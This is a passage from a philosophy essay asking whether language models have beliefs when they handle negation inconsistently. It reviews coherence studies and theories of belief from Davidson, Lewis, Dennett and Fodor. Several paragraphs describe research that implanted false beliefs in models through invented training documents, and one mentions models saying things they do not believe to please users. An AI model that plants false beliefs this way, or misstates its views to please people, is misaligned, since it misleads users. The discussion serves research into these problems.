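As a further control, Li and colleagues asked whether the label was one of the other two, which means the same as "not X" but contains no negation. Qwen was too reluctant to say yes to this as well, which suggests that the word "not" wasn't the main problem. A general reluctance to say yes to broad claims, which has little to do with understanding negation, would explain both results.

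The answer words themselves can also cause errors. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) asked small open models to judge whether answers were correct, using "No", "False" or "0" to mean "correct". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.48 with "No" and 0.47 with "False", but 0.75 with "0", so it could follow a reversed code when the symbol had little meaning of its own. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.80 with "No", so not all small models have this difficulty.

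*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's answers should agree even across separate conversations, because separate prompts give separate estimates of the same probabilities, and a bookmaker can place bets in as many conversations as he likes. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) sensibly limits tests of coherence to one role at a time, since a model can play different roles and it isn't clear that a weather forecaster and some other character should share their probabilities. Li and colleagues' pairs meet this condition because only the question changed, while the instructions and the text stayed the same.

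### Probabilities that should sum to one

Early work on models' probabilities tested rules beyond negation. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as the probability of A, plus the probability of B without A, minus the probability of "A or B". The models' answers often broke these rules in the same pattern as people's answers do.

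Zhu and Griffiths didn't ask for the probabilities of A and not-A directly, but the theory they favour makes a prediction about them. On this theory, someone judges a probability by drawing *N* mental samples and then pulls the result towards 0.5. If the underlying probability is θ and β measures the strength of the pull, the average judgment is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 0.9 becomes a judgment of 0.82, and 0.1 becomes 0.18. The two judgments still sum to one because the pull lowers one by as much as it raises the other. But the judgments can break other rules of probability. Underlying probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.25 for "B without A" and 0.75 for "A or B" are coherent because the first two add up to the third, but they become judgments of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, which don't add up. A system can therefore be perfectly consistent under negation while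 its other probabilities are incoherent.

Direct tests show that some models fail on negation too. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models to forecast events that happened after their training data ended. If *a* is the forecast for a statement and *b* the forecast for its negation, they measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee against the model:

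V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

This measure is zero when the forecasts sum to one. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failure. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from summing to one, but they give about 0.06, because the measure is stricter near 0 and 1.

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation test on 58% of question pairs from prediction markets and 52% of pairs from news articles, so being able to reason first didn't make it consistent. But it failed about as often when the second question was a paraphrase of the first (56% and 53%). Much of its inconsistency may have come from unstable forecasts that would have changed with any rewording.

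Consistency under negation also wasn't a reliable guide to accuracy. Across the models, the correlation between inconsistency under negation and forecasting error was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Inconsistency on a check of conditional probabilities correlated more strongly with error, at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent under negation, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate.

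How researchers obtain the probabilities also matters. Li and colleagues measured Qwen's probabilities in two ways. They applied a definition close to Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence to the first token of the answer, and they asked the model to state its probabilities in writing. They compared both sets of results with those of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

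| Source of the probabilities | Average distance from summing to one | Average sum | Pairs on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 7% |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 1.05 | 12% |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 42% |

For the same questions, Qwen's first-token probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to less than 1, while the probabilities it states sum to slightly more than 1. Treating either set as Qwen's real credence requires a reason for choosing it over the other. The first-token sums also conflict with the sampling theory, which predicts an average of 1.

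Recent models that reason before answering do far better on simple checks. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on short sets of records such as the past accuracy of several news sources. He asked each question in a separate conversation. Some checks compared a statement with its negation, and others tested whether the probabilities of all the possible explanations summed to one. Across both kinds of check, the median error was at most 0.02 for every model and 0.000 for three of them. A median can hide some large errors, but these figures are far below Qwen's 0.293. GPT-5 also met the negation requirement almost perfectly in an earlier comparison with human judges, according to Li and colleagues.

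Harder checks still separated the models. Potash asked how likely a claim was, how likely it was that a particular source was careful, and how likely the claim would be if the source were careful or careless. The last three kinds of answer together imply a value for the first. In one of his examples, the source is careful with probability 0.258, and the claim has a probability of 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it isn't:

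0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed the implied value by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average error, equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. Passing the negation check is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's probabilities are consistent more broadly, as the sampling theory would suggest.

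The difference between Potash's results and Li and colleagues' may not be due to reasoning, because the models and the questions differed too. Within each of Potash's models, longer reasoning about the same question didn't improve results on the harder checks.

### Size and training

Larger models did better in some of these tests. Zhu and Griffiths found smaller deviations in larger models, and repetition in the Gemma family fell from 61% to 37% as the models grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters. But size doesn't improve every kind of consistency. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stayed consistent as the text it was working from grew longer. Every option in its multiple-choice questions was correct, so that a model couldn't score well just by being good at the task.

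Consistency didn't improve with size alone. Further training on code and mathematics did improve it, but the models trained this way also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and surface consistency don't necessarily go together. They didn't test negation, so their result is only a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from the Gemma models.

Training can increase a model's belief in a claim even when the training text warns that the claim is false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents that presented false claims as facts. In some versions, a notice at the top said that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notices weakened the effect but did not always prevent it. Yet when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were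 false.

One possible explanation is that training rewards a model for predicting every word of a document, and a notice at the top leaves the other words unchanged. However, when the researchers told the model to pretend that the information was true, training no longer implanted the belief effectively. It is unclear how far the result extends to ordinary negation, because the documents still presented the false claim in detail below the notice, whereas "Paris is not in Spain" denies the claim in the same sentence that mentions it.

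### An ability that models use unreliably

By late 2026, models were writing long mathematical proofs that computers could check step by step. Such proofs depend on negation. A proof by contradiction, for example, shows that a statement is true by assuming it is false and deriving something impossible, so confusing a statement with its negation at any point would invalidate the proof. Models that can write such proofs can plainly handle negated contents, so they satisfy the version of negation consistency that requires only that a system can have attitudes to them.

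A finished proof doesn't show how reliably a model uses this ability. The model may have reasoned at length and discarded many failed attempts, and the checker would have rejected any proof that contained a mistake. In everyday use, nothing checks the answer, and Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that some widely used models often get negated questions wrong.

That could matter for attributing beliefs even if the ability is real. One reason to say a model believes Madrid is the capital of Spain is that this predicts its answers, as Smolin and Wilder's single degree of belief did across differently framed requests. If the model avoids "Madrid" only half the time when it should, the attribution predicts its answers to negated questions poorly. But the errors follow a pattern, so an observer who knows which answers a model usually gives can predict many of them without supposing that it no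 longer believes Madrid is the capital. We can make a similar allowance for people who agree with both a survey statement and its reverse.

Yoon and colleagues asked each model the two questions separately. A better test of whether the errors are slips would be to show a model both of its answers and ask whether it stands by them.

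## If belief is what best makes sense of behaviour

Whether a model that handles negation inconsistently still has beliefs depends on what having a belief requires. Interpretationists think it requires behaviour that beliefs and desires explain well, and that what goes on inside the system doesn't directly matter. A woman who looks at the sky, cancels a picnic and picks up an umbrella believes that it is going to rain, because that belief, together with a wish to stay dry, explains what she does better than any alternative. On this view, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) put it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them.

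This theory of belief seems the most likely to support a negation requirement. We make sense of what people do by finding it reasonable given what they think and want, and few things are less reasonable than accepting both a statement and its negation. But the philosophers who developed the theory knew that people are often unreasonable, and they allowed for this.

### Davidson's interpreter

Donald Davidson approached belief by imagining someone interpreting an unknown language from scratch. In his *Radical Interpretation* (1973), a speaker named Kurt says "Es regnet". If he says it under a clear sky, either the words don't mean that it is raining or Kurt is wrong about the weather, and the remark alone doesn't settle which. The interpreter therefore has to assume that Kurt is mostly right about his surroundings and mostly consistent. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity,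 and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls its two halves correspondence and coherence. Davidson thought that if no interpretation made Kurt's beliefs largely true and consistent, there would be no reason to say that he had any.

An interpreter looks for negation early. W. V. Quine, Davidson's teacher, proposed that an interpreter can recognise a language's word for "not" because adding it to a short sentence that speakers accept produces one they reject, and vice versa. Davidson's interpreter also looks for the logical words first, using sentences that almost everybody accepts almost all the time. If a whole community seemed to accept sentences together with their negations, the interpreter would most likely have picked the wrong word for "not".

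In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson also argued that someone who wonders whether a gun is loaded must believe that a gun is a weapon, that it is a fairly lasting physical object, and a great many other things, or else the thought wouldn't be about a gun. But he declined to say which other beliefs are necessary. Any particular one could be missing as long as enough of the rest were in place.

Davidson also had a reason to give negation a special place among the logical words. As Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he held that a creature can think only if it has the concept of being mistaken by its own standards. To suspect that I am wrong to believe a gun is loaded, I have to be able to consider that it isn't loaded. This supports the version of negation consistency on which a believer must be able to have attitudes to negated contents,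 but it doesn't imply that the believer always handles them correctly.

Davidson returned for years to the puzzle of inconsistency within one person's mind. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (2004, first published in 1982), he wrote that irrationality is "a failure within the house of reason", so only a largely rational creature can be irrational. His *Incoherence and Irrationality* considers only people who depart from their own standards, not those who merely disagree with their interpreter about the facts or about what is reasonable. He couldn't make sense of someone accepting a contradiction, but he thought a person could accept each of two contradictory statements separately if something kept the two beliefs apart. He suggested that a mind contains several partly independent structures of belief.

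According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson regularly drew conclusions about what belief is from how an interpreter has to work. That inference is open to question, because people could have beliefs that no interpreter is in a position to discover. David Lewis found a way to put the question of interpretation that avoids this difficulty.

### Lewis on Karl and others like him

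Lewis (1974), in an article also called *Radical Interpretation*, supposes that we already know every physical fact about a man named Karl, and asks what makes it true that Karl believes one thing and not another. His answer is that Karl has whatever beliefs and desires best fit both the physical facts and our common-sense principles about people. One of these principles is a more careful version of charity, on which we assume that Karl forms beliefs from his evidence in roughly the way we do, but not that he agrees with us. If his evidence was misleading, charity may require us to attribute a mistaken belief to him.

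Another principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, he chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. We can compare his options this way only if his beliefs are coherent enough.

Suppose Karl has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it won't. Taking an umbrella is worth 8 to him if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Taking the umbrella scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.6 and leaving it scores 5, so he takes it. Dividing both credences by their sum, 1.2, gives about 0.58 and 0.42, which sum to one and rank such options in the same order. An interpreter who worked from choices like this one would attribute the consistent credences to Karl and miss the inconsistency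 in his actual ones.

The inconsistency matters when an option has the same value whatever the weather. Suppose Karl could stay in, which is worth 7 to him either way. Staying in is worse than taking the umbrella if we value it at 7, but better if we calculate its value case by case, which gives 0.7 × 7 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.4. So Karl's attitudes don't determine which he should prefer, although many of his other choices still make sense. Lewis asks only that a person's attitudes conform to the principles "more or less", and Karl's could easily do so.

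Lewis later also allowed that Karl might count as believing he is a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in most people, even if it doesn't play that role in him. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he compares Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator. In that model of calculator, a certain physical state amounts to having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17, because of what the state normally does. If a defect stops the state from doing its usual job in one calculator, we still say that the number is in the register.

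This could excuse an unusual person who accepts both p and not-p, but it does much less to excuse a language model. Lewis insists that such failures must be exceptional within the kind. All copies of a model have the same weights, so if one copy systematically mishandles "not", they all do, and there is no sound majority to compare it with. Perhaps the relevant kind is language models in general. Lewis admits that it may be unclear which kind to use, and that if the best interpretations conflict, then to that extent there is no fact about what Karl believes.

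### Dennett's patterns

Daniel Dennett was the most permissive of the three about what can count as a believer. You can try to predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or its program, but the easiest way is to assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. He considers any system whose behaviour it reliably predicts a believer in the full sense.

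As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, Dennett holds that interpreting something as a believer is enough only if this explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. This answers the objection that thermometers would count as believers, because attributing beliefs to a thermometer doesn't help us understand it better.

In Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), the interpreter starts by assuming that the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never believes both a claim and its negation, then lowers these standards as the evidence requires. Negation consistency is therefore part of the ideal, but the interpreter expects to have to relax it.

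When an agent makes a mistake, there may be no good answer to what the agent believes at that moment. In Dennett's example, a boy sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter, and hands back 11 cents. Perhaps he thinks that 25 minus 12 is 11, that he has handed over 13 cents, or that the price is 14 cents. Each belief would explain the wrong change, but each may clash with other things he says and does. Dennett doubts that there must be a fact about which one he held. To explain the slip, we have to look at how the boy's mind works rather than at what he believes.

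A pattern can be real despite a good deal of noise, as Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991). He printed several pictures of the same black and white bars, with a different share of the dots scrambled in each. The bars are really there in a noisy picture, he says, if "bars, with the following exceptions" is a shorter description than a list of every dot. Suppose that black and white dots are equally common, so that listing them takes one bit (a single yes-or-no answer) per dot. If the bars predict 90% of the dots, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 0.47 bits per dot, saving more than half. If they predict 75%, the saving is only about a fifth, and at 50% there is none.

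A belief could become harder to discern in the same gradual way. Attributing it lets us predict a great deal about a system if the system nearly always acts on it, somewhat less if there are regular exceptions, and nothing if the system's behaviour matches the belief no more often than by chance.

### From a broad pattern to a single pair

Taken together, these views suggest the following argument for requiring consistency under negation:

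1. A system has beliefs only if some interpretation in terms of beliefs and desires makes good sense of its behaviour.
2. An interpretation makes good sense of behaviour only if the system comes out largely rational on it.
3. A largely rational system rarely believes both a statement and its negation.
4. So a system that has beliefs rarely believes both a statement and its negation.

Suppose a model answers yes to both "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation. It doesn't follow that the model fails to believe that the earth orbits the sun, or that it has no beliefs. The argument's conclusion is only that believers rarely contradict themselves in this way. One failed pair would be evidence of no belief only if believers never did so, and Davidson, Lewis and Dennett all reject that claim.

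It doesn't even follow that the model believes both statements. On these theories, an answer is one more piece of behaviour to interpret. Lewis complained that Davidson's method relied too heavily on language to reveal beliefs, and his own preferred method begins by treating speech like any other behaviour. An interpreter might therefore decide that a model that says yes to the negated question has misread it, if everything else the model does fits the belief that the earth orbits the sun.

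Failure on a large share of pairs would be more serious. If a model accepted a thousand ordinary statements along with their negations, the claim that it rarely believes both would be hard to defend, and Quine's criterion would give an interpreter reason to doubt that the model meant "not" by "not". She might then stop crediting it with beliefs that involve negation. Whether she could still credit it with affirmative beliefs depends on whether Davidson was right that all thought requires a grasp of error. Many philosophers who credit animals with beliefs think he was wrong.

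The argument does rule out some kinds of inconsistency. None of these philosophers could easily make sense of a system that accepted "The earth orbits the sun and it doesn't" as a single thought, understood it, and carried on. But tests that use contrast pairs can't find this kind of failure.

### How much consistency is enough

Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) tries to say how far someone can fall short of ideal rationality and still count as having beliefs. He first argues that perfect consistency is out of reach. One way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is to go through every combination of true and false, and each additional independent belief doubles the number of combinations. He imagines a computer that checks each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. It would need more than 20 billion years to check just 138 beliefs.

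Requiring nothing would be no better, because if a belief were compatible with any behaviour, we couldn't use it to predict what the believer would do. Cherniak's middle position is that a believer must make some of the inferences that follow from its beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies that arise, but needn't always do either.

Cherniak's argument about computing time doesn't justify a model's failures on negation, since comparing a statement with its negation takes a single step. His argument about memory is a better justification. He points out that people can think about only a few of their beliefs at once, and two inconsistent beliefs may survive for years because they never come to mind together. A model that judges p and not-p in separate conversations is in much the same position, so Cherniak's standard requires little more of it than possible consistency.

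Eric Schwitzgebel is less interested in where the minimum lies, because he doubts that every case has a yes-or-no answer. On his account, a close relative of interpretationism, to believe something is to fit a stereotype, a cluster of tendencies that we associate with the belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, go there when thirsty, and feel surprised to find none. People can fit only part of a stereotype. In *In-Between Believing* (2001), Schwitzgebel discusses slowly forgetting an old college friend's surname. For years you might recognise it on a list but fail to produce it when asked. He thinks that at some point it is neither quite true nor quite false that you believe this is his surname, and that a description of what you can and can't do leaves nothing out.

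Being in between is different from having a credence of 0.5. A person with that credence is undecided in every situation, whereas someone who is in between may be sure in one situation and at a loss in another. If a model confidently names Madrid as the capital of Spain, and just as confidently names it when asked for a city that isn't the capital, an average of the two wouldn't describe either answer.

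### The objection from delusions

In *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009), Lisa Bortolotti argues that belief doesn't require even a background of rationality. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, usually their husband or wife. They maintain this despite overwhelming evidence, and many never look for the missing person. One patient Bortolotti discusses came very close to accepting both p and not-p when she said that her husband had died and the hospital had cremated him, but also that he was a patient on her ward.

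Bortolotti thinks we should still take such people to believe what they say. Doing so helps explain what they feel and how they treat their families. She also denies that delusions are irrational in some special way, since ordinary prejudices and superstitions also resist evidence and conflict with other beliefs. We often predict people successfully because we know how they are irrational. If you know that a friend always underestimates how long a journey takes, you can predict when she will arrive without assuming that she reasons well.

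An interpretationist can reply that the deluded woman also had many ordinary, sensible beliefs. She knew what a husband was, what cremation was, and that she was on a hospital ward. Without such beliefs, we couldn't say that her beliefs were about her husband at all. Lewis could add that she is exceptional among people. In *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, Henderson (1987) argues similarly about interpreting foreign cultures. He sees charity as a way to produce a first rough translation, which leaves the interpreter free to discover irrationality later.

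The reply seems right to me about the woman's understanding, but it only defends the need for a broad background of sense, which can't justify denying a belief because of one contradiction. It also doesn't answer Bortolotti's point about prediction. The friend who is always late is easier to predict if we attribute the error to her, and the same is true of a model that tends to give particular answers to negated questions.

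### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). In their formulation, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". Smolin and Wilder tested a version of this by predicting models' responses from a single degree of belief.

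Besides kidney disease, the nine models had to judge whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. Each case came with 16 requests, three for an estimate of how likely something was and 13 for a decision.

Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets of three. For example, a model might have to screen a patient if the chance of disease was at least one third, decide whether to screen given that missing a case was twice as bad as a needless screening, or accept or refuse a bet that won 2 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 otherwise. Anyone who maximises expected value will make the same choice in all three.

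Smolin and Wilder treated the degree of belief as a hidden number behind all 16 responses, which comprised three statements of likelihood and 13 decisions. The probability that the model states should be near this number. For each decision, the chance of a yes should rise with the number and pass one half at some threshold. Smolin and Wilder estimated the thresholds from one set of cases. On new cases, they estimated the hidden number from the three statements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated it from the decisions and used it to predict the statements.

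For highly capable models, the predictions put a share of 0.8 to 0.95 of comparisons in the right order, a measure called concordance. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions. With the best models, the predictions also remained accurate for kinds of request and subject matter not used in the fitting, and a single stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance.

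Some of the weaker models seemed to contradict themselves, often needing a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have a degree of belief that influences all its responses, but that the model doesn't convert this belief into numbers and choices in the same way each time. A similar explanation could apply to some failures of consistency under negation.

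The experiment can't confirm this, because none of the 16 requests asks about the negated claim. The models never had to say how likely it was that a patient did not have kidney disease, so high concordance is compatible with any amount of inconsistency between contradictory sentences. (The requests also told the models to reason before answering, and a quick reply to a negated question might still go wrong.)

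Such a request would be easy to add, but concordance would be a poor way to score it. Suppose a model gives three patients probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 of having the disease, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 of not having it. Each pair sums to 1.3 instead of 1, but one hidden number per patient still orders both sets of answers perfectly, so the concordance would be 1.

A model that ignored "not" would give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 both times. These answers are perfectly predictable too, so they would pass a test of predictability unless it also required the second set of answers to fall as the first set rises. Smolin and Wilder impose requirements of this kind on the responses they study. Wilder defends them in a blog post, arguing that predictability isn't enough for belief because any behaviour makes sense if we attribute strange enough beliefs and desires. Some standard of rationality has to connect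 the beliefs to the behaviour, even though neither people nor models fully meet it.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider unstable behaviour potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. If a small change of wording produces a very different response, it is hard to see the responses as serving one goal. They offer two replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs, in which case answers from different conversations don't contradict each other. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says things it doesn't believe.

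They also discuss coding agents, which plan their work, write code, run tests and try again when something fails. It is natural to explain this behaviour by saying that the agent believes certain things about the code. An agent that treated "the test did not pass" like "the test passed" would repeatedly stop too early, so success on long projects is evidence that the agent can handle negation, much as computer-checked proofs are.

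### A model that sometimes fails with "not"

Suppose a model receives 120 requests that depend on whether Madrid is the capital of Spain. The table shows how many of its responses match what we would expect from a rational agent who believes that Madrid is the capital.

| Request | Number | As expected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, such as addressing a letter to a Spanish ministry | 100 | 97 |
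| "Is it true that Madrid is not the capital of Spain?", in various settings | 10 | 8 |
| "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain", in various settings | 10 | 5 |

In all, 110 of the 120 responses (92%) are as expected. The opposite belief, that Madrid is not the capital, would account for 15 at most. On Goldstein and Lederman's formula, the model very probably believes that Madrid is the capital. But the figure depends on the choice of requests. With 100 ordinary tasks and 50 of each kind of negated question, the same rates of success would give 162 out of 200 (81%). The formula doesn't specify how to choose the requests, or whether 81% is high enough.

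Dennett would probably be quick to attribute the belief to the model. He would treat its seven wrong answers to negated questions like the boy's 11 cents, and look for their cause in how the model works. Lewis would assign the model a high credence that Madrid is the capital, because no other credence fits its behaviour nearly as well. He couldn't dismiss the errors as a defect in one copy, but he wouldn't need to, since a model that makes a few errors can still more or less conform.

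It is harder to say whether Davidson would attribute beliefs to the model. The pattern in the table is coherent enough for him, and the model usually treats "not" as negation. But he objected that Turing's test, which a computer passes if an interpreter can't tell its answers from a person's, shows nothing about how the computer's words connect with the world. According to Cavell, Davidson held that meaning anything requires a history of dealing with other speakers and with objects. A model that has learned only from text might lack beliefs on his view even if it never made a mistake with "not".

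Schwitzgebel would say that the model fits most of the stereotype for believing that Madrid is the capital, and would see no need for a verdict on the remaining cases. If the model also failed on half of the ordinary tasks, he would call it an in-between case. Bortolotti would say that the belief explains what the model does on the ordinary tasks, and that the contradictory answers are no reason to stop attributing the belief.

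Cherniak would look at what the model does when someone shows it both answers together. If it at least sometimes withdraws "Madrid" as its example of a city that isn't the capital, it satisfies the condition he sets for every believer. If it never makes such a correction, with this pair or any other, it fails that condition, even if it addresses letters to Spanish ministries correctly.

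## If belief is an inner representation

For a representationalist, behaviour is only evidence of belief. To believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain, a model must have an internal state that represents Madrid as the capital, and that state must function as a belief. A system could behave just like a believer without having such a state, or have one and still not behave as a believer would.

### Sentences in a box

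Jerry Fodor defended the best-known version of this view in *Psychosemantics* (1987). In outline:

a system believes p if and only if it has an inner representation that means p and plays the role of a belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, this role includes serving as a basis for inference and combining with desires to produce actions. Suppose you have a representation that means "It is raining". It is a belief if it leads you to infer that the streets are wet and, because you want to stay dry, to take an umbrella, but a desire if it leads you to seed the clouds. Philosophers often say that a believer has p in their "belief box". According to the encyclopedia, the phrase stands for whatever role in the mind's computations makes a representation a belief. It doesn't refer to a place in the head. Fodor also thought that these representations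 are built from parts, as sentences are, in an inner language that he called the language of thought.

A belief box can contain two sentences that contradict each other. Language agents, which combine a language model with a memory written in ordinary sentences, come close to literally having such a box. Suppose an agent's memory contains "The library closes at six", saved on Monday, and "The library doesn't close at six", saved on Friday. When someone asks the agent to plan a visit, it retrieves a few relevant sentences from memory. It plans to arrive before six if it retrieves only Monday's sentence, and looks up the new closing time if it retrieves only Friday's. Each sentence guides the agent's plans when retrieved, so on Fodor's view the agent believes both.

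Fodor's test for beliefs and desires has three parts. The states must be the kind of thing that can be true or false, or satisfied or not. They must cause things. And our everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them. *AI Wellbeing* applies the test to language agents and finds it hard to deny that they pass. One everyday generalisation is that people who become convinced of p stop believing not-p, so the test requires some consistency. But "largely true" allows exceptions, so an agent that is inconsistent about library hours but consistent about nearly everything else could still pass.

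How much consistency belief requires may depend on human psychology. Some philosophers think that science has to discover what role beliefs play in people. If that role turned out to include constantly checking for contradictions, an agent that didn't do this might not have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* accepts that, on this kind of view, systems built very differently from us may not have beliefs.

Something like the agent's two sentences may also occur inside a model. In one of the experiments in *Believe It or Not*, researchers trained a Llama model on invented documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two objects divides the force by eight instead of four. The model then used the false law to solve physics problems. Yet when they showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with it, the model correctly picked out the law as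 false. A representationalist can say that it had representations of both laws and that different tasks called on different ones. (It might instead have had only a weak representation of the false law, which the request for criticism overrode.)

Widespread contradictions would be harder to accept, because Quine's criterion raises doubt about whether a speaker's word means "not", and the same doubt applies to an inner symbol. But if the symbol doesn't mean "not", we have no reason to say the system believes any contradictions.

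### Beliefs that nobody stores

Someone who knows that Paris is in France also believes that it isn't in Spain, Peru or any other country. They probably don't store a separate representation for each of these nearly 200 beliefs. Dennett's example is that most people believe zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, although they have probably never thought about it. Representationalists usually reply that we store a smaller set of core beliefs and count as believing whatever we can readily infer from them.

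This reply matters for negation because many of the beliefs in question are negative. If a model stored "Paris is in France" but couldn't infer "Paris is not in Spain" from it, the model would lack the second belief but still have the first, and its stored beliefs would be consistent.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes lasting beliefs, which you have even when asleep, from judgments you are making now. He suggests that a neural network's weights would encode lasting beliefs and its activations current judgments. Truth probes read activations, so a wrong reading for a negated sentence is evidence of a failed judgment, but the weights may still encode the fact.

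### If a mind can think p, can it think not-p?

Fodor also gave a reason to expect more of a thinker. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), he and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity and explained it by supposing that thoughts have reusable parts. A mind that has parts for John, Mary and loving, and can combine them, can build both thoughts.

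If thoughts are built from parts that can be recombined, and one of those parts means "not", a mind that can think p can also think not-p. This supports the version of negation consistency that requires a believer to be able to have attitudes to negated contents. But systematicity doesn't guarantee that a mind has a part for "not". A creature that could think only about who loves whom might recombine its concepts perfectly yet be unable to deny anything. And a mind that can think not-p might still believe both p and not-p.

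The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* mentions a companion argument from inferential coherence, which holds that a mind able to make one inference can usually make others of the same form. Someone who can rule out Madrid as an answer because it is the capital of Spain should be able to do the same with Paris and France. The models in Yoon and colleagues' experiments didn't work this way, since they were more likely to repeat an answer if it was also their usual replacement. A defender of Fodor could call these failures slips, like those of a person who understands "not" but answers too quickly. But the failures depended on the particular city, which suggests that the models weren't applying a general rule.

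Fodor and Pylyshyn aimed their argument at neural networks. They thought a network that could represent p but not its negation would be just as easy to build as one that could represent both, so a theory of the mind based on networks would make systematicity a coincidence. Language models are neural networks, and the evidence about them is mixed. The direction that Nguyen and colleagues used to insert negations into translations behaves much like a reusable part, since it could negate sentences on many subjects. But Goldstein and Levinstein point to the "reversal curse", in which a model that is competent with "A is B" fails with "B is A". They also cite an argument that language models do combine parts in the way Fodor had in mind.

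### Thinking with maps

Not all representations are like sentences. In *Thinking with Maps* (2007), Elisabeth Camp argues that a creature could think using something more like a map. Like sentences, maps have parts that can be rearranged systematically, so they can explain some of what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain. But maps are poor at expressing negation.

A map of Europe shows that Paris is in France. It has no separate mark for the fact that Paris isn't in Spain, although anyone can work this out from where Paris is. If all you know is that Paris isn't in Spain, that is harder to map, because Paris could be in any other country and a map has to put it somewhere or leave it off. A mapmaker could write "not here" across Spain, but that would be adding language to the map.

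An ordinary map can't easily contradict itself, because it shows each city in one place. A system that stored its beliefs in this format couldn't have contradictory beliefs about where cities are. For the same reason, it would be hard for the system to have explicit attitudes to negated contents, such as "Paris is not in Spain".

Goldstein and Levinstein describe evidence from Gurnee and Tegmark that language models have map-like representations. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2 models' activations for place names. When they plotted the probes' outputs for thousands of names, the points formed a recognisable map of the world. This doesn't establish that the model uses the map to answer questions, because a probe can recover it either way.

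There is better evidence that a small model called Othello-GPT uses its representations. It learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. Probes trained on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The model appears to represent a square as white or as blank, either of which implies that it isn't black, and to have no separate representation for "not black".

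Chalmers counts map-like states as what he calls generalised propositional attitudes. A mouse's map of its surroundings can be right or wrong about where things are, even if it has no sentence-like parts. Even a thermostat, on his account, can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. He chose the broader term partly to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, so having such an attitude requires much less than being a believer. But anyone who says the mouse has beliefs about its surroundings has accepted that there can be beliefs without an explicit "not".

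If a model's knowledge of geography is map-like, the model has to translate between a map and a sentence to judge "Paris is not in Spain". It could translate incorrectly even if its map is accurate.

### What makes a state a representation

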